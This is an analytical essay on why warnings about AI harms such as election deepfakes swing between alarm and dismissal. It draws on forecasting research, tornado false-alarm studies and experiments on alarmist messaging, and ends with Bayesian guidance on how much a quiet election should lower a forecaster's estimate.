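The economist Anthony Downs described a similar pattern in a 1972 essay on environmental politics. In his "issue-attention cycle", experts know about a problem before the public does. The public then discovers it, becomes alarmed and eager to solve it, realises how much a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. Downs thought this happened especially with problems that hurt only a minority. Sexual deepfakes fit his description well, since the abuse kept growing while most of the coverage was about elections. But Downs gave no timetable, so almost any rise and fall in coverage would fit his cycle. Americans' concern about AI stayed near 50 percent from 2023 to 2025 instead of falling as he would have predicted.

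In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) tracked about 1,500 English-language news sources and found that the share of stories mentioning AI, elections and threats together rose after 2022 but had declined by May 2025.

A Financial Times analysis, summarised in Calcalist's *AI deepfakes fail to disrupt elections in 2024*, measured how often users' community comments on X mentioned "deepfake" or "AI-generated". The share peaked at 7.5 percent around the launch of ChatGPT-4 and reached 4 percent around a launch of Elon Musk's Grok. It was just over 1.5 percent during Britain's 2024 election and about 2 percent on the day of the US election.

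This is consistent with new products drawing more attention to deepfakes than elections do, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, these are shares of all comments, and people comment on many other things on election day. If there were four times as many comments as usual, 2 percent of them would contain more mentions of AI than 7.5 percent on an ordinary day. Second, a launch gives millions of people a new tool, so there may have been more fakes to talk about.

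### Confident experts get quoted

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years testing experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* puts the total at some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination, which is how well a forecaster gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

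The experts were barely more accurate than a baseline that gave each outcome a probability of one third. They were less accurate than simple rules that extended the recent trend, but far more accurate than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Experience made little difference. The people Tetlock called foxes, who combined many small and conflicting ideas, were more accurate than those he called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything.

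Tetlock's book reports that the media value single-mindedness in pundits, the trait of his "hedgehogs," and that this trait is inversely related to good judgment. His newspaper article *The problem with punditry* gives figures for the extremes between 1985 and 2005. "Doomsters" gave an average probability of 70 percent to bleak outcomes that happened 12 percent of the time, and "boomsters" gave 65 percent to rosy outcomes that happened 15 percent of the time. Pundits in both groups seldom faced consequences for these errors.

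If about 12 percent of the bleak outcomes being forecast occurred, a forecaster who gave each one a 70 percent chance would have a Brier score of about 0.44, where lower is better. A forecaster who said 12 percent each time would score 0.11, and one who said zero would score 0.12. Someone who dismisses every warning can therefore easily earn a reputation for good sense.

Tetlock also measured how far people changed their minds after a surprise. Foxes moved about 59 percent as far as the rules of probability required and hedgehogs only 19 percent, with some hedgehogs moving in the wrong direction. A cycle of alarm and backlash seems to require the opposite, that people change their minds too much. But commentary can swing even if no commentator changes his mind, as long as reporters quote people who warn after an alarming demonstration and people who mock after a quiet election. That would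 also explain why the surveys were so steady. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by counting who gets quoted when.

Experts of every kind made excuses for their errors. Many said they had nearly been right, but almost none made the same allowance for rivals. Others said they had made "the right mistake" because it is better to be safe than sorry. That can justify a precaution, but it is a poor defence of a stated probability. Even after Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for such arguments, the hedgehogs scored worse than the foxes.

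The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions experts would find easy, which made them look worse than they are. He is probably right about the comparison between experts and the chimp. His objection matters less for the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, because both faced the hard questions. Collins suggests that experts answering a survey may not have tried very hard. But UCLA Anderson Review describes two later tournaments in which social scientists committed to making monthly forecasts for a year and still did no better than the general public.

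Foxes had a weakness of their own that bears on warnings about AI. When Tetlock asked experts about the many ways Canada might or might not break up, instead of simply whether it would, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average instead of 1, and the foxes' added up to 2.09. Imagining each path in detail made it seem more likely. For the same reason, a report that describes twenty ways AI could cause a disaster may alarm a thoughtful reader more than it should.

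### Why one famous success can be a bad sign

Reporters often introduce forecasters by their greatest success. BuzzFeed News, for instance, headlined its 2018 profile of Aviv Ovadya "He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis". Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability.

Suppose 100 people forecast every year whether something extreme will happen. Ten are bold and predict it in half of all years, more or less at random. The other 90 are careful and seldom predict it. When an extreme event does happen, the people who predicted it could be mostly bold or mostly careful, depending on how often the careful ones can anticipate such events.

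| Chance that a careful forecaster foresees an extreme event | Bold share of those who called one event | Bold share of those who called two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 16% | 24% |

In the first row, about five bold and four or five careful forecasters predict the event correctly, so more than half of the newly famous forecasters come from the worst tenth of the profession. That share is even higher among forecasters who succeed twice. In the second row, extreme events are easier to foresee, so a correct prediction is a reasonably good sign of skill.

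Denrell and Fang tested the idea that people who correctly predict extreme events tend to be worse forecasters overall, using two laboratory experiments and forecasts of interest rates and inflation from The Wall Street Journal. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reports that the analyst who correctly called the most extreme events (six) missed by 41.5 percent on average, while the others missed by 17.4 percent. One economist correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

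The finance blog Daily Speculations objected that the forecasts covered only three years and that the result was partly built into the measure, because anyone who often makes extreme forecasts will have larger errors. Frequent extreme forecasts do produce larger errors, but that is also the mechanism Denrell and Fang were describing, so the data illustrate their argument more than they test it. Denrell also assumed that the newspaper's forecasters had no incentive to exaggerate. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, had examined whether they did, using forecasts from the same newspaper's panel. They found that several forecasters were biased and that most could not beat a rule that predicted no change.

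Denrell says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". This is too strong if some people have better information. AI companies see their own models weeks or months before the public, so their staff may well be better informed when they predict what AI will soon be able to do. They have no such advantage in predicting how voters or criminals will use it.

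By the same reasoning, some people who dismissed a danger that turned out to be real had judged it sensibly. Denrell points out that those who expected the Beatles to fail were probably being reasonable, given what they knew. After the band succeeded, people dug up those predictions.

### Thinking that other people are gullible

Some warnings assume that the audience is easily influenced. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi tested whether it explains fears of misinformation, in four surveys of about 300 people each in Britain and the United States. The best predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation was how much more gullible they considered others, especially strangers, than themselves. People who worried more were also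 more willing to share alarming stories about misinformation.

Dislike of new technology, by contrast, was only a weak and inconsistent predictor, which counts against explaining the fear of AI misinformation as one more technology panic. The surveys were correlational, so they cannot show which belief came first.

In a British survey cited by Calcalist, about 94 percent of respondents were concerned about deepfakes, but 15 percent said they had seen a harmful one and 5.7 percent a political one. People fooled by a deepfake would not have reported seeing it, so the true exposure was probably higher.

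People who show the third-person effect believe that media influences others more than it influences them. They may be overrating their own resistance or underrating other people's. In the Utah Valley University experiment, almost 60 percent of viewers took a deepfake for a real video. People who think strangers are easily fooled by a fake are therefore right, but many of them are wrong to think they wouldn't be fooled themselves. They may still overestimate how many strangers will change their vote because of it.

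### Who gains from a warning

Simon and Altay blame the alarm over AI and elections partly on technological determinism, the belief that technology drives society and cannot be stopped. They then list more specific reasons:

- AI companies attract investors and customers when people think their products are powerful, even if the claims are frightening.
- Computer scientists get treated as authorities on society, which is outside their field.
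- Strong claims get more attention, and attention brings researchers and commentators funding and status.
- Politicians want to look active, and a new technology is easier to discuss than inequality.
- Many people believe that rules must come early, before a technology becomes entrenched.
- Some of those who warn have personally seen governments or mobs use digital tools against them.

Simon and Altay deserve credit for candidly including the last two reasons. They also give rare direct evidence that experts overestimated the danger. At the end of one expert working group's meetings, every participant admitted they had expected AI to play a bigger role in the 2024 elections.

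But Simon and Altay do not estimate how much each reason matters, and most of the reasons have a counterpart among people who dismiss warnings. Start-ups lobby against rules that would burden them, politicians who promise growth would rather not discuss risk, and mockery attracts readers too. Simon and Altay also had a forecast to defend, having predicted in 2023 that the fears were overblown. Interests like these are a good reason to check what someone says, but they don't show that the person is wrong.

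### Do AI companies warn in order to advertise?

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies use a cleverer tactic, talking about the end of civilisation so that politicians will worry less about discrimination and deepfakes today. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused.

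Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, call the alarm about AI an inverted moral panic. In the usual kind, newspapers and officials turn on a group with little power. Here the industry's own leaders raise the alarm, and warning that a product could destroy the world makes it sound impressive. Expensive safety rules could also keep smaller competitors out of the market.

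If the warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect companies to give up little for them and to stop when they began to hurt sales. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, but Anthropic gave up more when it withheld its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic also gained enormous publicity and the gratitude of the large companies it gave access to. Still, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have sold the model.

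Resignations are better evidence that a warning is sincere. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, had quit and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill humanity. Within a day or so, one member of Congress had renewed his call for an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, was organising a briefing for senators. According to Axios, the labs were "in full panic" about public hostility even before this. If such warnings are meant as advertising, they are working badly, because they make legislators want to shut the product down.

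A company's marketing can benefit from a sincere employee's fears, and Coxon's sincerity does not make his forecast accurate. Kayser-Bril offers no memo or testimony about what the executives intended, and he doubts that they secretly agreed on the strategy. AI companies have probably profited from warnings at times, but there is much less evidence that they issue them for that reason.

### The backlash of 2024

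Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic", describes the turn against AI warnings in Techdirt's *2024* (2024). She writes that two open letters and a wave of media appearances in 2023 brought talk of human extinction into mainstream politics. Campaigners then asked for licences, limits on computing power and criminal penalties. These demands met resistance in 2024. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the European Union's AI Act, said the regulatory bar had perhaps been set too high. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for certain harms, after start-ups and academics campaigned against it.

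Her account and Kayser-Bril's cannot both be complete. She says people warning of extinction got the EU to cover general-purpose AI in the Act. He says the same warnings helped the industry weaken much of the Act. Both could be partly right, about different clauses, but each writer blames extinction warnings for the result they dislike.

Nearly all of Weiss-Blatt's evidence concerns the burden of regulation, so the backlash she describes also differs somewhat from that of the alarm cycle, in which people turn on those who gave warnings because a predicted harm didn't happen. Mazzini worried about legal uncertainty for companies, and a politician can oppose a strict law without thinking the danger is imaginary.

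A reader called Arianity commented under the article that nobody had expected these disasters within 12 months, so treating 2024 as a failed prediction was a "strawman". Another reader answered that Weiss-Blatt had never said so. A third remembered hearing throughout 2023 that AI would cause extinction in 2024, but named nobody who had said it.

The quotations in the article support Arianity's view. Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company, said he did not expect humanity to survive the century and was unsure it would survive the decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of shutting down AI development, expected a smarter machine to kill everyone but gave no date in the quoted passage. None of the quoted warnings had a deadline that passed by the end of 2024. People who say the "doomers" have already been proved wrong are mostly attacking predictions that few credible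 people made.

This defence also means that the people who gave the warnings can't take credit for them, because no outcome could have proved them wrong. The proposals for regulation are slightly easier to check against events. Weiss-Blatt notes that one group wanted to ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, which would have included Meta's Llama 2. Many people then used Llama 2 without any catastrophe. That should have made anyone who thought such models dangerous enough to ban somewhat less worried, although a proposed limit is not a forecast, and someone might want one to guard against a 1 percent risk.

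Weiss-Blatt wrote that the panic had peaked and fallen. It had fallen among some lawmakers, but alarm in Congress was bipartisan by September 2026.

### Choosing convenient examples

James Lewis, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, dismissed extinction warnings in the center's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* by listing earlier alarms that he considered false. His list includes predictions of famine in the 1960s and overpopulation in the 1970s, and a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. Lewis counts this warning as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But 7 million is the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimates that there were about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. A pandemic began within about a year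 of the pundit's warning and killed on roughly the scale he had named, so the warning was largely accurate.

People who warn choose examples too. Kayser-Bril uses cigarette makers, who disputed a real harm, but a writer who started from comic books would have reached a different conclusion. Both sides can even use Y2K, either as a scare that came to nothing or as a disaster that programmers prevented. The choice of people to quote matters as much as the choice of cases. Weiss-Blatt quotes the most extreme advocates of regulation, while a defender of the warnings can find a venture capitalist who thinks AI is no riskier than a toaster.

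### Does "panic" explain anything?

Luccioni and LaCroix describe a moral panic as public outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. By that definition, critics need to know that the harm is small before they can call a warning "just another technology panic," so the label is not evidence that the harm is small.

Orben more usefully defines a technology panic as a time when intense worry about a technology grips the general population. Researchers can measure that worry before anyone knows whether it is justified, so a panic in this sense can be about something real. Simon and Altay borrow her phrase but describe the cycle as one of "overreaction", which implies that the worry is excessive.

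*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it. If fear of AI were mainly fear of the unfamiliar, the people who use it most should worry least. But Axios describes ordinary managers who find AI modestly useful, while the people who work on it all day are frightened. The expert panel also thought a major AI disaster by 2050 was much more likely than the public did. Some of this may be self-selection, because people who already fear AI sometimes go to work on making it safe, but unfamiliarity cannot be the main reason for the experts' concern.

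The end of a panic does not prove that there was nothing to fear. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) points to "privacy panic cycles" over portable cameras and, later, drones, which faded as people got used to the devices. But people also lost some privacy to cameras. *Social media and moral panics* treats panics as campaigns in which interested parties try to shape what the press reports. Researchers can at least investigate who organised and paid for such a campaign, whether it promoted a warning or dismissed one.

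The coverage of deepfakes in 2018 had many features of a technology panic. Politicians made speeches, commentators predicted the end of truth, and attention faded when the elections passed quietly. The word "panic" describes the coverage fairly well, but not what was happening to the women whose faces were already in the videos.

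## Experiments and field studies on false alarms and alarming messages

Researchers can use tornado warnings to test whether a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning, which quotations from critics of AI warnings cannot show. American forecasters issue thousands of tornado warnings, each for a particular place and time, and about three in four are false alarms. Some researchers have found that these false alarms make people less likely to protect themselves, while others have found no such effect.

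### False alarms and tornadoes

Psychologists call the idea the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped coming when he shouted. Shlomo Breznitz wrote a much-cited book about it, *Cry Wolf* (1984), and many weather forecasters believe it. A briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023), at University College London, repeats the claim that hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting people to act. Researchers usually measure the problem with the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that come to nothing:

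false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings)

If tornadoes follow 25 of 100 warnings, the ratio is 75 percent. Tornadoes that arrive without a warning do not enter into it.

The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used regression to estimate how false alarms affected deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, holding other factors constant. When an area's false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), a tornado there killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. The economists had data on casualties but not on behaviour, so they could only infer that people had ignored the warnings.

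Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence before issuing a warning, but then they miss more tornadoes and give people less notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had done this, and Simmons saw merit in the change. His own 2009 estimates imply that the gain and the loss roughly cancel out.

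*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on 804 telephone interviews about what people did in response to 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. The interviews took place within about a month of each event. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. Each extra ten percentage points in the ratio was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any precaution, and 39 percent lower odds of taking shelter instead of doing nothing. For someone otherwise equally likely to shelter or do nothing, the chance of sheltering falls from 50 to 38 percent.

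Interviewees had little idea how common false alarms were. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency at one or two out of ten, although more than half of alarms in most areas were false. These ratings did not predict who took precautions.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, got a different result from online surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states. The actual false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87 percent, but respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at an average of 39 on a scale of 0 to 100. The correlation between the two was almost zero (about 0.01). The actual ratio did not predict whether people had taken precautions. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken precautions, with about 8 percent higher odds for each extra ten points on the scale.

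Lim and colleagues also asked how people would react to a false alarm. About 58 percent agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, and 38 percent agreed that they would second-guess it. People reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Lim and colleagues concluded that undecided forecasters should issue the warning. But people may be less conscientious after hearing several sirens in one spring than their survey answers suggest.

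### Why the studies disagree

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Allowing for sampling error, the interviews imply that a 10-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate reduces the odds of taking precautions by 7 to 28 percent. The online surveys imply an effect between a 6 percent fall and a 15 percent rise, so the two ranges do not overlap.

However, the range estimated from the interviews is almost certainly too narrow. Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people but studied only 17 events, so they had at most 17 different false-alarm ratios to compare. Neighbours experienced the same storm, and the regression did not account for its strength, although some of the storms were violent tornadoes and two produced no tornado. The county ratio also included the year of the storm, so a storm that produced no tornado raised the ratio and gave residents less reason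 to shelter. This could explain part of the effect even if nobody had learned to distrust warnings.

The surveys have the opposite weakness and could easily have missed a real effect. Each county had received about 13 tornado warnings over five years, so luck accounts for a good part of the differences between their ratios. People also had to remember what they had done after a past warning, perhaps years earlier.

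The difference between actual and perceived false alarms matters more for understanding the cycle. The US National Weather Service calculates the actual false alarm ratio from its records, but it doesn't tell people when a particular warning was false, so someone who takes shelter may never learn whether a tornado touched down five miles away. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that did not come true, but 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them spoke of lies.

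In the southeastern surveys, people's perceptions of how often false alarms occurred were almost unrelated to their opinions of how accurate warnings were. Perceived frequency was therefore probably not an estimate of the false alarm ratio, since someone who thinks most warnings are false should also think that warnings are inaccurate. People who take warnings seriously may remember more of the times when nothing came, which would explain why those who perceived more false alarms took more precautions. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom"* describes a similar survey result, in which experience of false alarms was associated with a heightened sense of risk.

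If the actual false alarm ratio does affect behaviour, it must do so without people knowing the ratio. For example, they might form a habit of staying put. Trainor and colleagues thought something like this was possible but urged caution because, to their knowledge, their study provided the first quantitative evidence of a direct link.

### Warnings that state a probability

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many false alarms each person receives. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes an experiment with 354 students at the University of Washington, apparently the same one reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015). Each student played the manager of a road-salting company, who saw a temperature forecast on each of 60 simulated nights and chose whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 of play money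 and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 20 percent.

Most of the students also got advice from a computer, and half of those students saw the probability of frost as well. A control group saw only the temperature forecast. LeClerc varied how readily the computer recommended salting, which changed the number of false alarms.

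| Computer advised salting when the chance of frost was at least | Warnings | False alarms | Frosts missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means students chose no differently from people who never saw the advice, and higher scores mean they followed it more. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, which indicates a moderate cry-wolf effect. Compliance rose at first, then collapsed at the 40 percent threshold, where the computer missed 11 of the 18 frosts. Making warnings rarer therefore increases compliance only until people start to notice the misses.

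For the students with the most false alarms, the computer's warnings were right 32 percent of the time, well above the 20 percent needed to make salting worthwhile. If they had followed every warning, their expected cost would have been about $963 a night. Those who got this advice without probabilities averaged $1,084, the same as the control group. They gained nothing from the advice, apparently because most of the warnings were wrong.

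Showing students the probability of frost lowered their expected costs more than reducing false alarms did. When the computer used the 20 percent threshold, students who got only its advice had an expected cost of $1,050 a night, while those who also saw the probability had a cost of $991. Raising the threshold to 30 percent without showing probabilities reduced the cost only to $1,033, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The cry-wolf effect remained even among students who saw probabilities, as those with the most false alarms had the lowest trust.

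Comparing all four thresholds in this experiment shows a clear cry-wolf effect, but comparing only the 20 and 30 percent thresholds does not. Writers can therefore cite the experiment as evidence for or against the effect. Lim and colleagues do both, listing it among studies that found no effect and later calling its effect moderate.

Two results from LeClerc's earlier experiments with the same task make probabilities look less helpful. When the chance of frost was between about 17 and 23 percent, which was just high enough to justify salting, students who saw that figure salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. Most people think of 20 percent as unlikely. Students who began with a run of poor forecasts also did not regain trust when the forecasts improved.

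### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Experiments on AI have more often tested the effects of alarming messages than the effects of warnings that did not come true. Some test Kayser-Bril's claim that talk about the end of civilisation makes people worry less about discrimination and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Two used only Americans, and the other used equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

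In three experiments, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first experiment, people then rated only what AI could cause. The second introduced ratings of how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be, and the third used all three measures.

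The stories about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But they had no consistent effect on concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which readers of the extinction stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, a change that could easily be chance. That estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about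 0.2 points.

This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers care less about present harms, but much weaker evidence about politicians. Readers can worry about a second danger without worrying less about the first, but a committee that spends months on extinction has less time for deepfakes.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that campaigners should talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. They work for organisations that try to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that move people, not ones that make forecasts more accurate. Their conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people were already more worried about immediate harms.

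### What warnings about disinformation do

Alarming messages can have side effects even when people believe them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, studied warnings about online disinformation in general, not AI in particular. In May 2022 they divided 1,790 Americans into three groups. One read an alarming article, one read a balanced article that cited the same studies but added evidence that disinformation reaches few people, and one read nothing. Participants gave all their answers on seven-point scales.

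| Change compared with reading nothing | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing disinformation as a problem | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with American democracy | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | +0.02 |

The alarming article also had no detectable effect on whether people accepted election results, valued open debate or supported democracy as a system. The falls in satisfaction and the rise in support for restrictions were barely statistically significant. With six outcomes, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one would be significant by luck, though only about a 3 percent chance that two would. *Too Much Alarmism*, by Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with 2,300 people in Austria and 2,300 in the Czech Republic. In its preliminary results, alarming messages increased polarisation but had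 no significant effect on satisfaction with democracy. The American drop in satisfaction may therefore be luck, or it may not occur elsewhere.

The balanced article changed people's view of the problem almost five times as much as the alarming one, partly because people who read no article already rated the problem 5.6 out of 7, which left little room for more alarm. A single balanced article can apparently reduce worry a good deal. The article gave readers real evidence that disinformation's reach was limited, so their response was not a backlash. They were no less willing to restrict online speech, even though they were less worried about disinformation.

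Warnings can also make people distrust things that are true. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, cite work by Ternovski and colleagues in which alarming accounts of deepfakes made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos. This is experimental support for part of Chesney and Citron's liar's dividend. It shows that warnings can spread doubt, but not that a guilty politician can benefit from it.

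Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Jungherr and Rauchfleisch told people that an earlier warning had failed, so their results cannot show whether failure leads to dismissal. Researchers could test this directly by showing everyone the same new warning, such as the one Norden and Harris gave about the 2026 midterms, after reminding a random half what people had predicted for 2024 and what happened. About 400 people in each half would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A third group could get the same reminder and also read about the safeguards platforms adopted in 2024, to test whether people excuse a failed warning when they know someone acted on it.

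### What carries over from tornadoes to AI

Tornado research gives some reason to doubt that a few failed AI warnings would make the public ignore the next one. Students in LeClerc's experiment received as many as 56 warnings in one sitting, and the resulting loss of trust was moderate. American voters have been through two national campaigns with prominent warnings about generative AI, which is very little repetition, if repetition is how failed warnings affect people.

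Tornado forecasters also learn quickly whether a warning was right, while many AI warnings stay unresolved for years. People can decide that an AI warning has failed before its date has passed, as some did in 2024 when they declared that the "doomers" had been proved wrong. Even in areas prone to tornadoes, people's perceptions of false alarms were almost unrelated to the actual false alarms. The gap is probably wider for AI, because most people learn whether a warning failed from commentators, who choose which warnings to bring up. A forecaster with an excellent record could therefore easily get a bad reputation.

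People may be more forgiving of false alarms about personal danger. A tornado can kill the person who hears the siren, the precaution takes a few minutes, and people feel relieved when nothing happens. A false alarm can also leave them more frightened. After officials mistakenly warned of a missile strike on Hawaii in 2018, some people's anxiety stayed high for at least two days, according to the University of California, Irvine. With AI, few voters feel relief when an election passes without a deepfake scandal. The precautions are often laws that impose costs on companies, which gives those companies a motive to point out that the harm never came.

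Official tornado warnings come from a single public agency, usually through local broadcasters. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of the actual false alarm ratio. AI warnings come from company executives, academics, campaigners and politicians, who often contradict one another. One person's failed prediction doesn't have to damage another's credibility, but it will if listeners think of them all as "the experts". Listeners can also choose the expert they already agree with, which participants in LeClerc's experiment could not do.

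The benefit of stating a probability is the most promising result for AI forecasts, but it may be smaller for them than for frost forecasts. LeClerc's students could see over 60 nights that frost came about as often as the forecasts implied. Someone told that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within a decade has no such record to check, and may take 10 percent to mean "no", as the students did with 20 percent.

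## How a forecaster can correct for the cycle

Commentators swing between alarm and mockery, but forecasters can keep their own estimates from following. The most useful habit is to work out before an event how far each possible outcome should move the estimate. After a quiet election, for example, forecasters can apply the change they worked out in advance, and the mood in the press matters much less.

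### How much a quiet outcome should count

Suppose a forecaster is torn between two views of deepfakes. On the alarming view, a deepfake has a 5 percent chance of deciding any given major election, and on the calm view the chance is 0.5 percent. She gives a 30 percent probability to the alarming view and 70 percent to the calm one, so her forecast for the next election is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 1.9 percent.

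Then an election passes and no deepfake decides it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, she multiplies her weight on each view by the chance that view gave to a quiet election. She then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100 percent:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.995) = 0.29

A quiet election was likely under both views, so seeing one barely helps the forecaster choose between them. Seeing sixty, roughly the number of countries that were due to vote in 2024, helps her much more.

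| Illustrative record | Weight on the alarming view | Forecast for the next election |
|---|---|---|
| No elections yet | 30% | 1.9% |
| 1 quiet election | 29% | 1.8% |
| 60 quiet elections | 3% | 0.6% |
| 60 quiet elections, if people notice only half of such events | 10% | 0.9% |

A critic who called the danger imaginary after the US vote alone gave the evidence from one election as much weight as evidence from sixty. But a forecaster who still gave the alarming view a 30 percent probability at the end of 2024 had ignored fairly strong evidence.

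Sixty is probably too many, though. The campaigns faced similar voice-cloning tools and platform rules, so the elections were not independent tests, and in some countries the ruling party was never going to lose. If the year provided only as much evidence as ten independent elections, the weight on the alarming view falls to 21 percent, not 3.

The last row of the table assumes that half of the decisive deepfakes go unnoticed, which makes the lack of known cases less reassuring. Half is probably too pessimistic for national elections, where the losers have strong reason to look for an excuse. But people do overlook events they are trying to predict. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, runs questions with a $10,000 prize pool on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts. One question was whether a senior military leader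 would join an election campaign in 2025 or 2026. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), forecasters were still giving this a 7 percent chance months after it had happened. Two AI forecasting systems noticed that a former vice admiral had filed to run for Congress in January 2026, less than six months after leaving active duty.

A forecast with a deadline should also fall as time runs out, even if the forecaster is just as worried. Suppose she gives a harm a 40 percent chance of happening during a calendar year and thinks the risk is the same every day. If it has not happened by the end of June, her forecast should be 23 percent (1 − √0.6). Bright Line Watch allowed for this by converting forecasts made in January and August 2026 into the risk over 100 days. The raw forecasts had drifted down, but most of the converted ones had barely changed. The exception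 was the chance that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition politician, which had gone up.

The group excluded seven questions that depend on the election calendar from this comparison, and a forecaster should also exclude questions about election deepfakes. The danger from deepfakes is greatest in the last days before a vote, so a June with few incidents is almost no evidence about the risk in November.

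### When a jump in capability weakens the old evidence

Sixty quiet elections are evidence about the tools people had at the time. Suppose much better tools appear, and the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that they make the old record irrelevant. If they do, her weight on the alarming view should return to its original 30 percent, and if they don't, it should stay at 3 percent. The average is about 16 percent, which doubles her forecast for the next election from 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

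The old evidence still counts for something, so a new model is not a reason for the forecaster to start over. To go above 30 percent, she would need a further reason to think the new tools are more dangerous than she first assumed. The experiments in which chatbots shifted voters' opinions might be one.

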